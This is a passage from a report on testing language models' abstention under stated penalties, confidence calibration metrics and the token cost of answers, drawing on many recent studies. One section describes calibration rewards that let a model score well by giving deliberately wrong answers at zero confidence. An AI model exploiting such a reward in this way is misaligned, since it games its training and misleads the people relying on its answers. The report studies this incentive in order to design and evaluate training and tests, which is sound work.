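All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At L = 9, GPT-5's score implies that it got between 15% and 20% of the questions wrong, assuming it got no more right than when told to guess. That is less than half its error rate with no rule, but at most 71% of the answers it gave were right, and the rule required 90%.

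A score below zero reflects worse on a model here than it did in the re-scored SimpleQA results from 2024. A model that knows the penalty, judges its chances accurately and follows the rule can decline hard questions, so they can't push its score below zero. All four models therefore overestimated their chances or failed to apply the threshold, and a tester can't tell which from the score alone.

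Stating L = 0 also shows which answers a model withholds by default. When GPT-5-mini was instructed never to abstain, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of the questions. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so most of its abstentions had been well judged.

### Offering abstention and raising the stakes

A model that abstains more when a prompt mentions abstaining may be responding to the stakes, or it may just be using a reply that the prompt offered. Moon separated the two effects in 12 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

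Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions, half from the quiz collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording with several thresholds. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often these models abstained, along with some larger models that Moon also tested.

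| | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With "I abstain" line, t = 50% | With "I abstain" line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% makes the penalty for an error nine times as large, but the checkpoints' mean abstention fell slightly, by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. When there was no scoring rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

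The model that abstained on 93% of questions had little room to abstain more, which could hide a response to the threshold. But four of the other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased each model's abstention rate by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Rewording the rule changed the abstention rate more than changing its number did. With the number set at 75%, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated in points, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. When the prompt had no scoring rule and only a sentence allowing the model to say it didn't know, it abstained 55% of the time.

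Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar pattern in a commercial model, GPT-5 mini. Their prompts announced 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and some also offered points for "I don't know". The results are for the 14,267 questions of PopQA, with the threshold worked out from the points:

| Points for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Share of questions answered |
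|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

Offering a small reward for abstaining cut coverage by 16 percentage points, and quadrupling the reward cut it by only 4 more. Changing the penalty for wrong answers had even less effect. With 0.4 points for abstaining, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to 99.4%, but the model withheld 48% of its wrong answers at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best policy was to decline every question, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

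Zong and colleagues' prompt asked for a best guess after every "I don't know", so they could count the right and wrong answers that the model withheld. Their score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Random abstention scores about 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.38 with the 0.4-point reward. Llama 3 8B, told simply to say so if it didn't know, answered 0.2% of the questions and scored 0.006. One weakness is that the guess came in the same reply, so the model could decline without giving up the chance to answer.

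*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on the least responsive models. Its test, RiskEval, gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The models' abstention rates and reported confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose.

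The prompt may partly explain this result. It gave the points but not the confidence threshold, so a model had to work out that with a penalty of 100 it should answer only if it was at least 99% confident. The prompt also asked for the model's best answer, which conflicts with abstaining. A second version that told the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference, but it still asked for a best answer.

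Stating the threshold doesn't solve the problem, though. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B the threshold, the exact words for abstaining and an example of their use. When they raised the threshold from 60% to 95%, the share of 200 TriviaQA questions that the model answered fell only from 78% to 75%. At the 95% threshold, 43% of its answers were still wrong.

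### Finding out which step fails

To follow a stated threshold, a model must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. Overall abstention rates are weak evidence of either.

Moon therefore also checked decisions question by question. A model whose confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the stated threshold is inconsistent if it declines a question at 50% but answers it at 90%. Moon asked the same questions at five thresholds from 50% to 99% and counted how many a checkpoint declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. Without the "I abstain" line, this happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3.

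Some of these reversals could be due to chance. When Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt, the final OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 of 100 questions. The main runs avoided that randomness by always choosing the most likely next token, but a trivial change in the prompt can still change a close decision.

With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%. A model that always abstains never reverses, so this drop doesn't show that the models followed the rule. Flat abstention can also be correct, because a model whose chance of being right is below 50% on every question should decline them all at every threshold.

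In a second check, the model does not have to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. If it is 95%, the model should give the answer at both thresholds.

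Moon measured how much more likely the checkpoints were to answer at a 50% threshold than at a 90% threshold when the rule called for answering at the first and abstaining at the second. Moon then subtracted the same difference for cases where the rule called for the same response at both thresholds. A checkpoint that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The checkpoints averaged 0.037.

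That figure probably understates what the models can do. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own assessment of the answer affected the decision about as much as the probability stated in the prompt. A model that shifts gradually from abstaining to answering also scores well below 1, even if the shift is centred on the right threshold. In a version of the test with no question, the average rose to 0.18. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a model will adjust its abstention when it has to judge its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, on only 20 questions, but was one of the models whose abstention barely changed in that setting.

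RiskEval instead compares each decision with the model's own stated confidence. It measures consistency as the share of questions on which the model answered or abstained as that confidence implied, and regret as the expected points lost by doing otherwise. A model that is 85% sure and answers at a penalty of L = 9 expects 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5 points. Abstaining would score 0, so its regret is 0.5. Wang and colleagues divide this by 1 + L, which gives 0.05, the gap between 85% and the 90% threshold for answering. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 26% of questions.

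Both measures make an overconfident model look better than it is. A model that answered every question and claimed 100% confidence each time would have perfect consistency and no regret, however often it was wrong. The measures are informative only alongside a check of whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't apply a threshold, a program can do it instead. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers. The program released an answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold.

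Coverage then fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, this scored 0.13 points more per question than the "I abstain" line, with which the checkpoints had answered only 7% of the questions. At 75%, the scores did not clearly differ.

The adjustment did not transfer well to other questions. After fitting on TriviaQA, the program answered 29% of PopQA questions at the 75% threshold and scored below always abstaining. Presumably the same self-assessment corresponded to a lower chance of being right on PopQA's obscure facts. Fitting on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which is the safer mistake, and it still beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold. In a separate test of OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, the program failed to beat always abstaining when fitted on 100 labelled questions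 but succeeded with 200.

Terven and colleagues trained an extra component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. Averaged over two thresholds, it released answers to 31% of TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter similar to Moon's released answers to 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, both methods scored lower than always abstaining would. The researchers also trained the model itself by reinforcement learning, but the results were inconclusive.

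Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models, but none reached zero. The models had stated too much confidence in wrong answers for even correct use of that confidence to raise their scores that far.

A threshold applied outside the model can make a product safer without changing the model's behaviour. Evaluators should therefore report whether they tested the model alone or the model with a filter around it.

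### Why leading models may differ from small ones

The leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's checkpoints did not. The difference remained when Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from a corrected edition of SimpleQA, where none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%.

Model size may be one reason. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more to the threshold when given the probability. Reasoning may be another, because a model that works through a question before replying can estimate its chance of being correct and compare it with the threshold. Moon's 12 checkpoints replied in at most 256 tokens, without a long reasoning stage.

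The evidence that reasoning helps is weak, however. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of 100 questions at a 75% threshold and 38% at 90%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, barely responded to the stated points in either RiskEval or I-CALM. Neither study stated a threshold, so the weak response could be due to the wording or to the model.

A system can also change its abstention rate in the right direction and still abstain far too often or too rarely. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but already declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

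None of these studies varied the offered reply and the threshold separately in a leading model, or checked such a model's decisions for reversals. None included the leading models of late 2026. They used questions with short, checkable answers, so it's unknown whether stating the stakes changes how a model writes a long report or carries out a task with tools.

### A test that separates wording from stakes

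A tester can measure the two effects with one set of questions and a few versions of the prompt.

1. Put each question to the model several times under the L = 0 rule to estimate its chance of being right. Keep plenty of questions where that chance is between 50% and 90%, because those are the ones on which its decision should change.
2. Ask every question with no rule and at L = 1, 3 and 9, each time with and without a line that names the reply for abstaining. The difference the line makes at a fixed L is the response to wording. The difference between L = 1 and L = 9 with the same wording is the response to stakes.
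3. Run one version twice and count how many decisions change. Reversals between thresholds are evidence of a fault only if they are more common than this.
4. In a separate conversation, ask for a guess on every question the model declined, and compare the shares of right and wrong answers it withheld.
5. Report the score at each stated penalty beside the always-abstain baseline and an outside threshold fitted on other questions.

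The estimates from the first step also show how much abstention should change with L. Model A's answers fell into four groups of 25, which were 96%, 76%, 48% and 20% right. If it judged each group accurately, it should decline 50 questions at L = 1, the same 50 at L = 3 and 75 at L = 9. Suppose it actually declines 55 at L = 1 and 58 at L = 9, an increase of 3 when the increase should be 25. If naming the reply had added 30 abstentions at L = 1, a tester who looked only at the total would have mistaken this effect of the wording for caution.

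The scoring rule should state both the points and the confidence threshold for answering, and the two have to agree. Moon noticed that an example in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a 75% threshold with a 2-point penalty, which implies a threshold of 67%. A model with 70% confidence should abstain under the stated threshold but answer under the penalty.

The tester should also include a paraphrase and some unusual thresholds, in case the model has learned particular prompts. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it mostly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Without that request, one version had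 answered almost none and the other about 5%.

A grader that searches only the opening of a reply for "I don't know" would miss some abstentions and could make a wording look less effective than it is. Under the plain rule, 12.7% of the checkpoints' replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% in effect abstained without declaring it there.

### Users rarely state a threshold

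Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering. A model could respond perfectly to stated penalties and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. This is a serious worry because the effect of one short instruction on Moon's trained model suggests that abstention learned with one kind of prompt can vanish with another.

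The stated rule is still useful despite this objection. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes instructions that its customers never see. It could put a threshold there, and it would need to know whether the model follows it. Stating the penalty also rules out one explanation for too many wrong answers, which is that the model misjudged the penalty.

A model's score on prompts that state a scoring rule doesn't show how it would score on ordinary prompts. Every such test should therefore include a version with no stated rule, scored at several penalties, so that readers can see what the model does when it isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer.

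A harder test would describe the situation without giving the numbers. The same question about a drug dose could come from a nurse about to give an injection or from someone writing a pub quiz, and a good model should need more confidence before answering the nurse. Kalai and colleagues see a role for testing whether models can judge how serious an error would be, but note that assessing different harms is difficult. A tester could avoid some of that difficulty by checking only that the model abstains more often for the nurse, without specifying how much more.

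## Checking stated confidence against results

A system can decline the right number of questions but choose them badly. Model B answered 60 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declined 30. Suppose a tester then makes it guess on those 30. If only 3 guesses are right, it chose well. If 24 are right, it withheld mostly correct answers. Its coverage and its score at every penalty are the same in both cases.

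Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, used such forced guesses to build the Refusal Index, which estimates the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. They tested five open models on SimpleQA, using prompts that made the models more or less cautious. The Refusal Index changed less for all five than SimpleQA's own combined score, which mixes accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions the model answered.

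A model that declines exactly the right questions may still not be calibrated. At L = 1, it should answer both when it is 51% sure and when it is 99% sure, so its decision to answer doesn't show how sure it is. To check calibration, a tester needs the model's stated confidence in each answer.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

| Method | What the tester needs | Extra cost per question | Main weakness |
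|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | Only the model's reply | A few tokens | Many models give high numbers whether right or wrong |
| Read the probability of "true" | Access to token probabilities | One short request | Many commercial models don't provide them |
| Measure agreement among repeated answers | Several answers and a way to group them | Nine more answers, if the tester uses ten | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |

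Asking a model to state its confidence takes the least computation of any method and, like measuring agreement, needs only the model's replies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to answer four-option questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess. Small models are bad at rating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give ratings close to the maximum more than 90% of the time.

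In the second method, which Moon's external threshold uses, the model judges whether its own answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method and found that the estimate improves if the model first receives several of its other attempts. Zong and colleagues could get token probabilities from Llama 3 8B but not from GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The third method asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as its confidence. Short answers must first be grouped by meaning, so that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as the same. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used a language model to group the answers. They found that raw agreement overstated accuracy, so they replaced each level of agreement with the accuracy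 they had measured at that level.

A model may have information about its own accuracy even when one method of measuring its confidence gives a poor result. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models, but the confidence the models stated was nearly unrelated to it.

### Ten answers scored by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right:

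| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30 points |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 27 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and results. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

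With one bin for each row, the ECE is (4 × 15 + 3 × 30 + 3 × 26.7)/10, or 23 points. If the tester puts the 60% and 70% answers in the same bin, that bin has an average confidence of 65%, and 67% of its answers are right. The underconfidence at 70% cancels the overconfidence at 60%, and the ECE drops to 7 points. With a single bin for all ten answers, the ECE is 5 points.

Narrow bins can also give misleading results, because a bin with one answer always has a large gap between confidence and accuracy unless the confidence is close to 0% or 100%. A tester should use the same bins for every model and publish the number of answers in each bin.

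The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 1.99, for a Brier score of 0.199. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened: c if the answer was right and 1 − c if it was wrong. For the ten answers it is 0.603, and lower is again better. It penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log total, and a wrong answer at 100% makes the log score infinite. Testers who use it therefore have to cap the confidence below 100%.

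Both are proper scoring rules, so the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the answer's actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives a worse score of 0.25.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose the same model assigns 70% confidence to all ten answers. Since seven are right, its ECE is zero however the tester draws the bins. But nobody could use these confidence levels to decide which answers to check.

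The model now lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The original ten answers make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 5, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, so the AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69. If the model gives every answer 70% confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as expected from random numbers.

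AUROC has the opposite blind spot to ECE. Like a risk–coverage curve, it depends only on the order of the confidence values.

The Brier score reflects both properties, and it is slightly worse for the constant 70% (0.210) than for the original numbers (0.199). But as Terven and colleagues point out, an improvement in the Brier score can't be attributed to calibration alone. The score also rewards accuracy. A model that gets 95% of questions right and always states 95% confidence scores 0.048 with no discrimination. A constant-confidence baseline is therefore useful for judging Brier scores, as the always-abstain baseline is for judging scores with penalties. It equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score a model would get by always stating its average accuracy.

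### When the doubtful answers are missing

Suppose the model had declined the three questions on which it was 60% sure. Its judgement is the same, but the scores on the remaining seven answers are different:

| | All ten | Seven answered |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 23 points | 21 points |
| Brier score | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Log score | 0.603 | 0.527 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Declining to answer the doubtful questions improved three measures but made the fourth, discrimination, much worse. The only remaining error has a stated confidence of 90%, which makes it hard to rank below the correct answers. A model that abstains well can therefore score poorly on discrimination.

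Measuring calibration only on the questions a model chooses to answer can also make it look worse. With the main prompt Zong and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.7 points on the questions it chose to answer and 10.4 on all questions, including the guesses it made after declining. Because the bias can go either way, no simple correction will work.

One remedy is to collect a best guess and a confidence for every declined question, as Zong and colleagues did, and score all the questions, both answered and declined. The confidence has to be the model's confidence that its guess is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told 14 models to report zero confidence when they gave no answer, and the models did so in 7% to 80% of their abstentions, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 Haiku mostly reported values such as 0.95,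 plausibly because it was sure about declining.

Another check is to compare systems at the same coverage. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini got 22% of its answers wrong, but it answered only 29% of the questions. Zong and colleagues' full prompt raised coverage to 56%, with 36% of the answers wrong. The 22% isn't comparable with that figure because coverage was lower. Releasing the answers with the highest stated confidence until coverage reached the same 56% gave 32% wrong, so ranking by confidence did better than the full prompt on this model, although the prompt did better on the two others.

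ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead count each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which adds 0.1875 on average. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions and had a Brier score of 0.133. Leaving the refusals out would have lowered this to about 0.12, level with GPT-5 at high effort. Many of the refusals in this test were about copyright, however, so they had nothing to do with doubt.

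### Evidence from frontier models

ConfidenceBench has 200 private questions, 50 of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times each. These are some of the results, with the constant-confidence baseline worked out from the accuracy:

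| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant-confidence baseline | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 9 points |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5 points |
| GPT-5, high effort | 76% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34 points |

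Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 beat its baseline by about twice as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same score partly by getting more questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence scored no better than a constant 69% would have, and Flash-Lite's did worse than that. The human, who had internet access and one minute per question, beat the baseline by the widest margin.

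A model with a low ECE on one set of questions may have a high one on another. *ConfidenceBench* reports an ECE of 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but *MSQA* (2026), a test of facts from many languages and cultures, reports 39. GPT-5.2 at high effort had the lowest ECE on *MSQA*, at 34 points, and most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a large difference in calibration between two newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, each asked three times. With only the relevant documents supplied, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence to 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 95% were right. The grader rejected some correct answers for their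 format, such as a date written differently, so the real overconfidence is probably smaller.

The most demanding test asked for predictions before the work began. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and give a probability for each. Instances of the model then worked on them for about three weeks. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, the researchers had 87:

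| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 open conjectures, and it solved 9. That is a remarkable result, but the forecasts were poor. Their ECE was 51 points, and their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The request may have inflated the forecasts, because the model had to find 100 problems that it rated at 50% or more.

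The ranking was still useful for deciding which problems to attempt first on a limited budget. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The size of this advantage is uncertain, though, because the model solved only nine problems in total.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on discrimination alone, with answers and confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Average AUROC was highest on applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest on formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66).

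A higher AUROC doesn't always mean that a model has become better at recognizing its own errors. The AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently gotten wrong. On the rest, it was about as confident as the older model. The AUROC also rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.5, but in that case the newer model was about 8 points less confident in the errors it repeated. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs both models' results on each question, not just the totals.

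Cacioli also withdrew a finding that came from a processing error. The program that read the replies had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it found no figure, which happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. Removing those entries raised the model's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.80.

None of these tests includes the leading models of December 2026.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty (c − y)². If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports c = p, the expected reward is

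p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its actual confidence. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages, a model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 37 points. Adding the penalty cut this to 3 points and lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 62.1%. When the model skipped its written analysis of its uncertainty, tokens per answer fell from 249 to 113 and much of the gain remained, with an ECE of 9 points.

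Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the balance between rewarding right answers and penalizing miscalibration affects whether a model gains by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets a perfect score. With one point for a right answer and twice the Brier penalty, a model that accurately states its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. The model would then do better to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence, which scores zero.

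They trained three small models to see whether this happens. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed, which makes some questions much harder:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers, minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
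| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy the most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. But on one set of mathematics problems it had almost no effect, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The formula can be used to identify a bad incentive, but not to predict whether training will lead a model to exploit it.

Tan and colleagues count "Unknown" as a wrong answer and so treat this behaviour as a fault. But in a test with L = 1, a model should decline to answer when its confidence is below 50%. However, the doubled penalty rewards a deliberately false answer just as well, as long as the stated confidence is zero.

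### Whether calibration carries over

Training improves calibration most on the kind of question used in training. The table gives ECE in points. The first number from Damani and colleagues is for a model trained only to answer correctly. The first number from Steyvers and colleagues is for GPT-4.1 mini before it was trained on a mixture of academic, mathematics and trivia questions.

| Study | Training questions | Tested on | ECE |
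|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 37 → 3 |
| | | Six other sets, average | 46 → 21 |
| | Mathematics | Mathematics | 26 → 10 |
| | | Five other sets, average | 49 → 25 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Mixture | Academic questions | 61 → 4 |
| | | Medical questions | 23 → 18 |
| | | Legal questions | 33 → 20 |
| | | Common misconceptions | 10 → 18 |

Some of the benefit carries over, but an error of around 20 points is still large, and training made calibration worse on common misconceptions. Discrimination transferred better. In the work by Steyvers and colleagues, AUROC rose on all three new kinds of question, including misconceptions, where it went from 0.67 to 0.73. This is possibly because a model can learn general signs of a doubtful answer, while the right confidence level for those signs depends on how hard the new questions are.

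The type of judgement matters as well as the subject. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. This didn't improve the percentages they gave for single answers, and training on percentages didn't reliably improve the comparisons. After training on both together, GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 13 to 15 points on the three new kinds of question, compared with 18 to 20 after training on percentages alone. On common misconceptions, though, its ECE of 13 points was still worse than the 10 it had before any training.

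Other results are mixed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and found much better calibration on SimpleQA, although the model knew few of the answers. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on whether answers were correct beat other methods on trivia but lost its advantage on biomedical questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer of signals inside the model between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted an adjustment on one data set and applied it to others. Agreement by meaning transferred best of three signals, so the method that needs the most computation may be worth using when the questions are unfamiliar.

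Moon's external threshold fits the same pattern, since it worked on trivia but failed on more obscure facts. A tester should therefore measure calibration on questions from the field where people will use the system, and fit any adjustment on a separate set of labelled questions from that field.

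## Measuring the computation spent on each answer

A tester who wants to know whether a model wastes computation first has to choose a unit. Every unit leaves something out, so two models can change places when the unit changes:

| Unit | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | How much a model writes, including its reasoning | The size of the model and everything it reads |
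| All tokens | Reading as well as writing | Reading a token usually takes less work than writing one |
| Price | What a customer pays | Discounts and margins can change while the computation stays the same |
| Time | How long a user waits | How much hardware was working during the wait |
| Energy | Electricity used | The result depends on the hardware and on how many requests share it |
| Arithmetic operations | The size of the calculation | Moving data also takes time and energy |

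Outsiders can rarely measure energy or count operations for commercial models, because providers don't disclose the hardware or the model's size. Most published comparisons use output tokens, price or time instead.

### OckBench

OckBench, the test on which Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly four times as many tokens as Opus 4.7, counts output tokens. Du and colleagues ran a varied group of models on questions from existing mathematics, coding and science tests. They kept the questions on which the models' average accuracy was between 10% and 90%, then chose those on which output token counts varied most between models. The final 200 questions include 100 on mathematics, 60 on coding and 40 on science.

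They ran 37 settings, where a setting is a model at one effort level. These are six of them, with the cost of the output tokens for the whole test:

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Cost | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 | 71.0 |
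| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 | 79.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash got one more question right than GPT-5.4 but used 26 times as many tokens. It still cost half as much to run, because its tokens were about 50 times cheaper.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, explain little of this gap. Du and colleagues ran one model's complete answers through several tokenizers, and the token counts differed by at most 10%. A difference of that size could still reverse a close result, such as the one between GPT-5.4 at medium effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used 3,263 tokens.

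A more serious possibility is that the tokens were miscounted. On mathematics, GPT-5.4 supposedly averaged 4,646 tokens at low effort, 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, although the number should rise with effort. If it really used as many tokens at medium effort as GPT-5.5 did (6,723), the 26-fold gap would shrink to 17-fold. OpenAI doesn't show the reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check by counting the tokens in it.

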